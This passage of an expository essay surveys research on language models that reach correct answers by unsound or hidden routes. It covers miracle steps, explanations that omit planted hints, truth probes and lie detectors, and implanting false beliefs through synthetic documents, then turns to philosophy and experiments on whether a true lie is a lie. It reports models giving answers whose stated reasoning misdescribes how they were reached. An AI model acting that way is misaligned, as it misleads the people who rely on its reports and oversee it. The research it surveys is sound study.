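The model tested two simple pairs, neither of which worked at *n* = 1. It then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It checked the pair only at *n* = 1, where both sides equal 2, and declared it a solution, which is an overgeneralisation. Finally, it tried to show that no other pair works, but treated applying *f* twice as squaring and arrived at *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1. Mang and colleagues class this as an irrelevant error because the final answer was still right. But the equation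 is false for every *n* above 1, so the model gave an answer that was wrong by its own algebra.

That suggests the model got the answer from somewhere else. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model give only a final answer, without reasoning, and collecting its 64 most likely candidates. On problems where it had produced a miracle step, the correct answer was among the 64 in 83% of cases, compared with 63% for the other types of false positive. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because answers in one of the competitions can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and 64 random picks would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model memorised some answers during training, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

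Stronger models produced false positives too. The researchers picked 32 questions on which every correct answer from the small model had been a false positive. They found false positives in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because the questions were selected this way, the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

### Errors that the answer does not depend on

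A flawed chain of thought does not show that a correct answer was luck, because the answer may not depend on the flaw. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReasoningFlow* by turning chains of thought into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it uses. They could then trace an error forward to see whether it reached the final answer.

In the reasoning models they studied, the errors divided as follows:

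- 79.6% had no connection to a final answer;
- 14.4% led to an incorrect answer;
- 6.0% fed into an answer that was nevertheless correct.

Many of the unconnected errors occurred on paths the model tried and abandoned. Models also explicitly corrected earlier steps, and when they did, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

Only the last 6.0% of errors fit the pattern of an unsound correct answer. The share of correct answers that are unsound could differ, because a long chain of thought can contain many errors and one of them may be enough to undermine the argument. The figures also depend on automatic labelling by two AI models, one that judged which steps were wrong and another that drew the links. A missed link would make a connected error look unconnected. The reasoning models were all open-weight, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

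Counting flawed solutions is a poor way to measure how often a model reaches the right answer by luck, because some errors don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step in each solution rather than the step most responsible for the answer, so some of their 24 cases may contain only a harmless error. When Mang and colleagues retrained their small model with rewards for good reasoning as well as correct answers, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to longer, more detailed derivations, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

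A step can also follow from an earlier one in the text without being influenced by it inside the model. Lee and colleagues hid one step from the model and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in a later step. If the text reflected the computation, hiding a premise should have had a large effect on the conclusion drawn from it. But the size of the effect predicted the links in the text little better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it.

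### Answers produced by a different process

A model's explanation can be mathematically valid and still misdescribe how the model got the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

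The stated reasoning supports the answer 95, so this is not a case of a correct answer resting on unsound reasoning. The model didn't get it right by luck either, since combining an estimate with an exact last digit works for many other sums. Its only error was in describing how it reached the answer. A reader who checked the written steps would have found no mistakes but learned little about the actual computation.

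Other researchers have planted hints to test whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, with hints such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

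If the planted hint is right, the model gives a correct answer with a derivation that played little part in producing it. Whether the answer is correct by luck depends on the hint. Following a knowledgeable professor is a reasonable way to form a belief, unlike following a pattern in the position of the answers, though it is still misleading to present the professor's answer as one's own calculation.

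Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied models' explanations of why their actions work. He put Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop where it looked at measurements, proposed a cause, chose a change and saw the result. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. In the other, it tuned the training settings of a small image-recognition network.

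| | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning the network | 60% | 90% |

If both compiler rates cover the same set of attempts, at least 31% of attempts succeeded with an explanation that didn't match. In one case, the model recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program did get faster, but only by about 1.3%, and the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

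The tuning task produced the opposite failure. The model correctly identified that a change of training method had made the network unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error on held-out data from 0.77 to 1.17. By the same arithmetic, at most 10% of the tuning attempts can have succeeded with a mismatched explanation.

Chacón Sartori counts an explanation as correct if the measurement it mentions moves in the predicted direction. This test is weak because the measurement could move for an unrelated reason, and a correct explanation could fail because the instruments didn't record the relevant effect. They recorded only three quantities for the compiler task, so failures of this kind may have been common. Chacón Sartori estimates an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points in the rates and argues that the contrast between the tasks holds despite this. But the tasks also differed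 in difficulty, in the number of available actions and in how much established advice the model could have learned. In an appendix, Chacón Sartori reports average success rates of 33.3% and 20.0% for versions that varied how much history the model saw, but does not explain how these relate to the 72%.

### When the model believes the answer

A model can believe an answer, in the working sense of giving it consistently, even if the reasoning it writes is bad. If it relies on a faulty method, such as striking out the sixes, its belief is true only by accident. A model that remembers the answer from a reliable textbook and then invents a poor derivation also believes the answer, on better grounds than the derivation suggests. But the model that announced a bet on "a small solution" may have had no settled belief before it checked the candidate, or even afterwards.

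Philosophers call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. As Chacón Sartori explains it, a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation doesn't know the answer, because the belief doesn't rest on the explanation. The written steps can't establish this connection on their own. Changing the problem gives some indirect evidence about it, because different sources of a correct answer should respond differently:

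| Source of the correct answer | Same problem in new words | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A sound method, with or without a slip in the text | Same answer | Correct new answer |
| A memorised answer | Same answer, if the model recognises the problem | Often wrong, sometimes the old answer |
| A faulty method that happened to work | Same answer | Wrong unless the coincidence recurs |
| A guess | Answer may change | Right only by chance |

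Rewording a question mainly tests whether the model's belief is stable, while changing the numbers tests whether its method is sound. For example, striking out the sevens in 17/74 also gives 1/4, but 17/74 is about 0.23. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors at Apple made many versions of school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy tended to fall when only the numbers changed. The models they tested are now old. A wrong answer to a new version also doesn't prove that the method is bad, since a model using a sound method can make arithmetic mistakes when the numbers are larger or more awkward.

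In one test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a model itself rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer the new version. A model could answer the original correctly, rewrite it successfully and still fail to choose "none of the above". Such a model may have picked the original answer because the option looked familiar, without understanding the question well enough to recognise when every option is wrong.

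Passing such tests is evidence that a model believes its answer, but not necessarily that it has good grounds for it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with physician-confirmed medical errors and found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat those errors. A model can reliably apply a mistaken rule to every version of a problem, including versions where the rule happens to give the right answer.

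## Can a model state a truth that its internal state marks as false?

Behavioural tests infer a model's belief from many answers, so they reveal little about any single answer. A truth probe uses the model's activations to classify each statement as true or false. If the probe classifies a true statement as false just as the model asserts it, the model may have said something true that it doesn't believe, or the probe may be wrong.

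### How a truth probe is trained and read

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect statements that are undisputedly true or false, about half of each, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at or near its last word, in one of the network's later layers. These models pass information only from earlier words to later ones, so activations at the start of a sentence cannot reflect how it ends.

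The recorded activations are a list of numbers, *h*. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

Pr(true | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant until the probability is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe had weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 0.5. The total would be 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe would classify the statement as true. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

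The probe receives only the activations. To check that it has learned more than the vocabulary of one subject, researchers test it on topics they left out of its training. They often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Researchers need the model's answer and the probe's classification for the same items to measure how often the probe classifies a true output as false. The AUC doesn't show this rate.

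### The four combinations

Those figures come from two studies. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a list of premises and asked whether a candidate conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and a single change of meaning had made the others invalid. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model judged whether answers to science questions met particular criteria. That study counted a judgment as right if it agreed with GPT-4o, which can be mistaken.

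| Output | Probe | Qwen3-4B checking conclusions | Qwen3-1.7B grading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,088 (90.7%) | 51.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 52 (4.3%) | 33.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 30 (2.5%) | 7.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 (2.5%) | 7.9% |

The four counts follow from other figures in Villuri and colleagues' paper, which does not print them. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 63.4% of them, or 52. The probe was right on 95.0% of all 1,200 items, or 1,140. Subtracting the 52 leaves 1,088 items where both were right. Since the model gave 1,118 right answers, the probe contradicted 30 of them.

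Probes sometimes contradict a model's true outputs. This happens for about 3% of the 4B model's right answers and 13% of the grading model's. In one grading example, the model correctly accepted that an answer gave the form of a wavefunction, but the probe classified the requirement as unmet. The paper treats this as a mistake by the probe, because the answer directly supported the requirement.

Most research concerns wrong outputs for which a probe finds the right answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where the model had picked the wrong value, and the probe recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. Because the experiment included only wrong answers, it can't be used to measure how often a probe contradicts a true output. *Legible Failures* (2026) included right answers too, and found that disagreement between output and probe predicted errors well,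 with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.95. A true output that the probe contradicts is a false alarm for such a detector, and the AUC doesn't give the number of false alarms. Detectors aimed at deliberate lies also look for outputs that the model represents as false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) argues that they can therefore miss deception by statements that are not false.

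### Why outputs and probes disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied these disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the models' direct answers with probes on three sets of questions and named three classes of disagreement:

- confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure;
- deception: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right;
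- heterogeneity: outputs and probes do better on different inputs.

The term "deception" is used here only to match earlier work and is not a claim that the models intended anything. Confabulation and deception both require a wrong output, so only heterogeneity covers cases where the output is true but the probe's result contradicts it.

On two of the three question sets, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues plot the shares without stating them, but the accuracies help to explain the finding. Subtracting the output's accuracy from the probe's gives

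(share with only the probe right) − (share with only the output right),

because the cases where both are right cancel out. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from search queries, GPT-J's answers were 61.8% accurate and the probe was 62.5% accurate. The two kinds of disagreement therefore differed by only 0.7 percentage points, however common each was. On CREAK, a set of factual claims, the difference was 20.6 points.

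Combining the output and probe probabilities gives more direct evidence of heterogeneity. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe was 88.6% accurate, and a weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate. The average could beat the probe only by using information from the output to correct some of the probe's mistakes.

In the study, most disagreements between the output and the probe occurred where one or both were uncertain. If the probe gives a true statement a contrary reading of 0.45, the model may therefore have no settled belief about it. The true output would then be closer to a lucky guess than to a truth the model rejects.

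### The gap between activations and answers

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of probes depended heavily on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, the internal measure had an AUC of 0.93 for Qwen2-7B. The model's stated probability that an answer was true had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. Another comparison in the paper gives 0.94 and 0.64 for the same model and questions, so the size of the advantage also depends on the set-up. On three standard question sets, the internal measure scored 0.91 to 0.97 and the stated probability scored 0.93 to 0.95.

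Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the model confidently asserting the misconceptions, so that its output reflects "the belief rather than its correctness". If they are right, a probe that classifies those misconceptions as false is detecting something in the activations that correlates with correct answers, not the model's belief. The experiment does not measure how often the model produces true outputs that the probe classifies as false, because the researchers supplied the right and wrong answers instead of letting the model choose.

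Villuri and colleagues looked for the point where information gets lost between the activations and the answer. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, although a probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.964. The margin, which is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information was still present in the output scores. But every margin was above zero, the point at which the answer changes from NO to YES. Fitting a new cut-off for the margin, without using the activations, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

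The probe's advantage over the margin was much smaller for the larger models. Its AUC was 0.076 higher for the 0.6B model, but only 0.010 higher for the 4B model and 0.008 higher for the 8B model. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge can therefore be read from the output scores, at least on this task and for models of this size.

The 0.6B model also shows that agreement with a probe does not rule out accidental truth. All 600 of its true answers were YES, and it would have answered YES whatever the conclusion was. The probe was 89.8% accurate, which means about 122 errors. Even if all of them were on valid conclusions, the probe would still have agreed with at least 478 of the true answers. Those answers came from the model's bias towards YES, although its activations also contained the right verdict. Where the probe contradicted a true YES, the same bias could have led the model to state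 a truth against its internal verdict, without any attempt to deceive.

### Whether a probe reads belief

The labels used to train a probe record whether statements are true, not whether the model believes them. For simple facts that the model knows, truth and belief nearly always coincide, so the training data can't distinguish a probe that detects belief from one that detects correctness. The probe could also have learned some other property that usually accompanies truth.

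Levinstein and Herrmann found evidence of this with negated sentences. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test sentences, raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

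That failure may be less serious in newer models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represented truth more consistently across negation, although not every model had a consistent truth direction. But adding negations to the training data does not remove other properties that coincide with truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives two examples, being both true and easy to verify online, and being both true and believed by most Westerners. A probe that had learned either property would do well on textbook facts but might classify an obscure truth as false.

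Plausibility is another such property. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nothing in the text could show whether the conclusion followed. A probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises present, so some of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The probe could therefore classify a valid but implausible-sounding conclusion as invalid, even if the model had worked out that it was valid.

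A probe can also perform badly on a new kind of question. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and applied them to HaluEval, which has a different structure. The AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, so false statements tended to score higher than true ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information. Other probes do transfer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one on plain sentences, and it still had an AUC of 0.92 in chat format for Llama 3.3 70B. Still, a probe reading that contradicts the model's statement is weak evidence until researchers have checked the probe on the same kind of text.

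In arithmetic, a probe that recovers the right sum may have found the model's own result, or it may have learned to add the numbers from their traces in the activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) considers both possibilities, but its evidence does not fully establish that the model cleanly represents the right answer. If the probe is doing the addition, a reading that contradicts the model's output may just be the probe's mistake.

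Context can also reverse a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers. On new questions, their probe then rated true answers as less factual than false ones. They suggest that the probe may have been tracking which behaviour the model treated as correct. If a model answered truthfully by mistake during the game, such a probe would classify the answer as false because it broke the rules, even if the model assigned the fact high confidence.

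Lampinen and colleagues then trained a probe on examples from both ordinary prompts and opposite day, so that it would still work when the expected answers were reversed. In conversations about the model's consciousness and about chakras, the probe's readings still reversed on questions related to the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for unrelated science facts. The model may have come to believe the claims in the conversation, or it may have been representing what is true within a role. Under either interpretation, the probe could mark a true statement in such a conversation as false. The study does not count how many of the model's true outputs were marked this way, because it measured activations for both possible answers to each question, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

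### Implanted false facts

Researchers can separate belief from truth by giving a model a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, including that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. In their most successful method, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with a claim, including invented news articles and textbooks, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended it when challenged.

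Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on 200 unrelated true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. This is the best evidence here that a probe can track what a model has come to accept, even when it is false. So if the altered model stated the correct baking temperature, a probe that classified the statement as false could be right about what the model believes.

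Results from a simpler method weaken that evidence. Slocum and colleagues also tried to persuade the model of each claim with system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The probes again tended to classify the implanted claim as true. But when the researchers told the model to answer according to what it really believed, it often went back to the correct answer. The probe had detected a change caused by the prompt, but the model abandoned the claim too easily for that change to be much of a belief.

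The probe might have classified the correct answers that followed a challenge as false. The main text does not compare outputs with probe readings answer by answer, so it is unclear whether the readings changed back when the answers did.

A different probe can also give the opposite result for the same claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". For instance, one probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

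### Telling a probe error from a contrary belief

When a probe indicates that a model disbelieves a true statement it made, either the probe is wrong or the model does disbelieve the statement. If such disbelief is rare, probe errors will usually outnumber real cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 true statements and disbelieves 10 of them, and a probe misclassifies its beliefs 5% of the time. The probe will correctly flag about 10 statements and wrongly flag about 50, so the model will disbelieve only about one in six of the flagged statements.

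Nothing in the logic test gave Qwen3-4B a reason to say anything other than what it believed, so on the behavioural definition its answers are evidence of its beliefs. Probe error or an unsettled belief is therefore a likelier explanation for the 30 true answers that the probe contradicted than the model saying something it believed was false. That reading would be more convincing if the model were playing a role or following an instruction that could explain why its answer differed from its belief.

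Testing the probe on more true and false statements cannot establish whether it detects what the model believes. If a model disbelieves a truth, a probe that correctly detects this will label the true statement false and be scored as wrong. Accuracy is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for a belief-like representation, which should also be coherent across related statements, work the same way across subjects, and help guide the model's output.

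A better test would use an implanted belief. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, leave another copy unaltered, and ask both to play a baker who insists on 350°F. Both would make the same true statement in the same role, but with different beliefs. A probe that classified the statement as false only in the altered copy would be tracking the model's belief. A probe that classified it as false in both copies would be reacting to the role, and one that classified it as true in both would be missing the implanted belief.

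Once a probe had passed, researchers could test a natural case by removing the role or instruction and giving the model tasks that depend on the fact. A model that really believed 450°F was correct should use that temperature when it writes a recipe or programs an oven. If it used 350°F throughout, the probe was probably wrong. These tasks should start from the same point in the conversation, since a model's beliefs can vary between runs.

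Researchers can also change the activations directly. Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while it answered questions. Its error rate was 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the direction influences answers in general, but not that any particular reading was a belief. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the direction that works for reading a state need not be the right one for changing it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that two quite different directions classified a model's errors almost equally well.

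Even if we confirmed that a model believed its output was false, that would not explain why the output was true. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) makes a similar point about models that choose a correct action but answer a factual question about the situation wrongly. The mismatch alone does not show that the model took a shortcut, or that its factual error affected its choice.

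## Is a lie that turns out to be true still a lie?

Even if researchers could establish that a model believed its answer was false and gave it to mislead someone, philosophers would disagree about whether the model had lied if the answer turned out to be true. On the subjective view, a speaker lies when their statement differs from what they believe (S ≠ B), and many philosophers add that the speaker must intend to deceive. The objective view also requires the statement to differ from the fact (S ≠ T). A failed lie like this one is therefore a lie only on the subjective view.

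The label "failed lie" fits both views. Wiegmann and Viebahn (2021) explain in *True lies and Moorean redundancy* that an objectivist can say the attempt failed to be a lie, while a subjectivist can say it was a lie that failed to be false.

### Arguments for the subjective view

Augustine held in *On Lying* (around 395) that a person may "say a true thing and yet lie", because we should judge speakers by what they had in mind, not by the facts. Aquinas, Grotius and Frege took the same view. Turri and Turri argued against it in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), but acknowledged that it had long been the standard view in philosophy and social science.

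The subjective view is attractive partly because it seems to leave lying entirely up to the speaker. Whether Ibbieta lied does not depend on where Gris went after they last spoke. But Emanuel Viebahn, himself a subjectivist, points out that luck can prevent a lie on any view. In his example, Xenia is on holiday in terrible weather and types a message to a friend saying that the weather is great. The app crashes before sending it, and Xenia doesn't notice. She tried to lie and thinks she did, but she hasn't told anyone anything. Subjectivists therefore need a further reason to think that bad luck about the facts can't prevent a lie.

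Another of Viebahn's arguments concerns what we need to know before we can say that someone lied. An antiques dealer, hoping for a higher price, tells a customer that a sketch is by Lyonel Feininger, although he believes it isn't. We seem to know that the dealer lied without knowing who drew the sketch. If lying required falsity, we would first have to find out whether Feininger drew it.

An objectivist could reply that we assume the dealer's belief about the sketch is correct and so take his statement to be false. That reply works less well when someone says they don't know the facts. Suppose Alex tells Bea that a party is cancelled, and a friend says, "He was trying to fool her, but I don't know if it's cancelled, so I don't know if he lied." This makes sense on the objective view, but it sounds wrong to Viebahn. He accepts that some philosophers may hear it differently.

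Wiegmann and Viebahn's argument relies on adding a few redundant words to a failed lie. Adam wants to watch a film with Berta, who would rather visit a national park if the weather is dry. His weather app shows no rain there, so he believes it is dry, but he tells her that it is raining. The app is faulty, and it is raining. On the objective view, Adam hasn't lied. Now suppose he says, "It is raining and I believe that it is raining." The second half is false, which makes the whole statement false, and Adam knows it. On the objective view, he has now lied, although Berta would have assumed that he believed what he said even without the added words.

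Objectivists could avoid this result by holding that "It is raining" already asserts, indirectly, that Adam believes it. But then his original remark would also contain a falsehood, and failed lies would count as lies. They could instead accept the result and argue that only the longer statement misreports what Adam believes. That answer is defensible, since people often hold speakers more responsible for what they say explicitly. Wiegmann and Viebahn report that one of their reviewers did not share the intuition behind the argument, so the argument makes the objective view look awkward but does not refute it.

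### Arguments for the objective view

*Lying, Fast and Slow* (Turri and Turri, 2021) gives three reasons to think that lies must be false. The first is that if we hear that a speaker lied about where Smith is and that the audience believed the lie, we conclude that the audience is wrong about where Smith is. That conclusion wouldn't follow if lies could be true.

In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) replies that "lie" can refer either to what someone does or to what they say. When we say an audience believes a lie, we mean the content, and "lie" in that sense is close to "falsehood". This does not show that the act of lying requires a false statement.

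Their second reason, taken from the philosopher Thomas Carson, is that people accused of lying seem to clear themselves by proving that what they said was true. Dougherty suspects the same ambiguity here. A simpler explanation is also available: accusers usually infer dishonesty from the falsity of the statement, so proof that it was true removes their evidence. If the speaker's diary showed that he had believed the opposite at the time, the same proof would be a much weaker defence.

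The third reason is the ancient puzzle about a person who says "I am lying". Suppose he believes that this statement is false. On the objective view, he is lying if and only if it is also false. But the statement is true if and only if he is lying, so it is true if and only if it is false, which is a contradiction. On the subjective view, his belief is enough to make him a liar, so his statement is true and there is no paradox. Turri and Turri argue that people find the statement paradoxical because they take lies to be false. This reaction is weak evidence for the objective view, however, because "This sentence is false" is paradoxical without mentioning lying, and people may hear "I am lying" as a loose version of it.

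### What people call a lie

Many philosophers on both sides want a definition that fits the ordinary use of the word "lie", so psychologists and philosophers have tested how people use it. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay ran the first such experiment in 1981. In one of their stories, Katerina hasn't studied for an arithmetic test and tells her mother that she is sick. To her surprise, she has a temperature and later develops measles. On a seven-point scale, 50 of 68 participants (74%) rated her statement on the "lie" side and 14 on the "not a lie" side. Turri and Turri object that the participants knew the purpose of the study, and that its stories differed in more ways than whether the statement was true.

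In 1990, Strichartz and Burton used puppet plays to test what children and adults count as a lie. In one play, Chris thinks that Spot the dog is in the doghouse and doesn't want his mother to know, so he tells her that Spot ran away, which turns out to be true. About 70% of the 30 adults called this a lie, fewer than 20% called it the truth, and the rest chose "something else". Preschoolers and first graders judged only by whether the statement was true. Fifth graders had begun to consider what the speaker believed. In 2021, Turri and Turri cited this study as strong evidence that falsity is central to the concept of lying, but that evidence came mainly from the youngest children.

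Turri and Turri's 2015 experiments were the first to suggest that adults might agree with the objective view. In the first experiment's story, federal agents are looking for Mary, who has exposed government corruption. Her friend Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, where she actually is. Half of the participants were asked whether Jacob lied, and the other half whether he told the truth. Across both versions, 78% said that he lied or didn't tell the truth. Only 8% said so when Jacob instead told the agents that Mary was at her brother's house, mistakenly believing it was true.

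Turri and Turri suspected that the first figure was too high, because participants might have been describing the situation as it seemed to Jacob, or saying "lied" to express disapproval of what he was trying to do. In two further experiments, new participants could acknowledge Jacob's attempt whether or not they said he had lied, and very few said he had.

Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *Lying despite telling the truth*, responded that the new options had changed the question. They repeated both experiments but added to each option that what Jacob said had turned out to be true. Most participants again said he had lied.

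| Year | Options for describing Jacob | Share saying he lied |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Yes or no | 78% |
| 2015 | Tried to tell a lie and succeeded, or tried and failed (with two similar options about telling the truth) | 5% |
| 2015 | Tried to lie and actually did, or tried but only thinks he lied | 10% |
| 2016 | Tried and succeeded *although* what he said was true, or tried and failed *because* it was true | 72% |
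| 2016 | Tried and actually did lie *although* it was true, or only thinks he lied *because* it was true | 81% |

### Why the options matter so much

On the subjective view, Jacob can hardly be wrong about whether he lied, because he knows what he said and what he believed. A participant who holds this view and has to choose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied" may therefore take the second option to mean that Jacob thought his statement was false when it was true. Once both options say that the statement was true, participants no longer need to use their choice to report that it was.

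Wiegmann and colleagues supported this explanation with a case where the right answer is not in dispute. In their story, Jacob makes a promise and tries to keep it, but fails. Most participants chose "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise" over "tried to make a promise and succeeded", even though Jacob clearly did make a promise. They were probably reporting that he had failed to keep it.

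The 2016 results also count against the idea that participants say "lied" to express disapproval. All the revised options said that Jacob had tried to lie, so participants could acknowledge his bad intentions without calling the statement a lie, but most still called it one.

In 2021, Turri and Turri tested the question again with a different story. Anthony asks his neighbour Karen whether her children swam in his pool while he was away. She thinks they did but says they didn't, and in fact they didn't. When participants chose between "Karen lied" and "Karen didn't lie", 67% said she lied. When the options were that she "thinks she lied and did actually lie" or "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", only 26% said she lied. In a version where her children really had swum in the pool, 95% said she lied with either pair of options.

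Wiegmann answered with three experiments in 2023. In the first, he told half the participants to answer from their own perspective and consider all the facts of the story. If people had been answering from Karen's point of view, the instruction should have lowered the share who said she lied. The share was 73% with or without the instruction.

In his second experiment, he gave participants Turri and Turri's options and then asked what their answer had meant. At first, 87% of one group and 82% of another chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie". One group then said how a researcher would classify their answer, and the other said how they would classify it themselves. Only 38% and 36% chose "Karen did not lie". Of those who first said that Karen "did not actually lie", 58% then chose "Karen did lie".

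An objectivist could reply that the second step merely brought back the plain question that Turri and Turri distrust. The experiment shows that many people didn't mean "did not actually lie" as a denial that Karen had lied. It doesn't rule out other influences on their second answer, although participants who began with a plain yes-or-no question were consistent across both steps 93–94% of the time.

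In the third experiment, participants chose between saying that Karen lied, although her statement was true, and saying that she didn't lie, because it was true. Of the 150 participants, 123 (82%) said that she lied.

### What the experiments support

The evidence favours the subjective view as an account of what most English-speaking adults mean by "lie". The share of people who call an accidentally true statement a lie is low only when the answer options ask them to separate lying from trying to lie, or from thinking one has lied. Those options gave an absurd result for promises, and the share is no longer low when the options also say that the statement was true.

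But whether a statement is true affects people's judgements. In another of their 2021 experiments, Turri and Turri made participants think for at least 30 seconds before answering a plain yes-or-no question, and warned them that they might have to justify their answer. When the statement was false, 94% called it a lie, compared with 58% when it was true. The criticism of their other response options does not apply here. Only about 60 people judged the true statements, though, so 58% is too close to half to show that most people would call them lies.

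People also took longer to judge true statements. When Turri and Turri asked participants to answer as quickly as possible, they took an average of 1.50 seconds for true statements and 1.29 seconds for false ones. They called 59% of the true statements lies, compared with 90% of the false ones.

Two of their other findings are less informative. In one experiment, participants read that Samantha was "lying" when she told her boss where a colleague was, and most concluded that the colleague was somewhere else. This inference is sensible on either view, because people usually know where their colleagues are, so a statement they believe is false will usually be false. In the other experiment, participants described Samantha's statement in one word, and 58% used "lie" or a related word when it was false, compared with 20% when it was true. But they were describing her statement rather than what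 she did, so Dougherty's distinction applies. They had also just read that the statement was "true" or "false".

Turri and Turri consider four explanations of the evidence as a whole:

- lying requires falsity, but other factors hide this;
- falsity is irrelevant, but other factors make it seem relevant;
- people have more than one concept of lying;
- falsity is typical of lies but not strictly necessary, as flight is typical of birds although penguins don't fly.

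They tentatively favour the last explanation, a retreat from their 2015 conclusion that lies must be false. It fits the evidence well because it predicts that people will classify most failed lies as lies, but more slowly and less often than ordinary ones. It is also compatible with the subjective view, which concerns what a lie requires, not what a typical lie is like. But the results can't rule out that different people have different concepts of lying. If about two-thirds of people held the subjective view and one-third held the objective view, the plain questions would have produced similar percentages.

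### Dishonest but not a lie

A failed lie is dishonest because it contradicts the speaker's belief, even if, as the objective view holds, it is not a lie. Turri and Turri also distinguish lying from dishonesty. They recommend that public debate focus less on whether politicians have lied and more on whether they have been dishonest, because people care mainly about the attempt to deceive.

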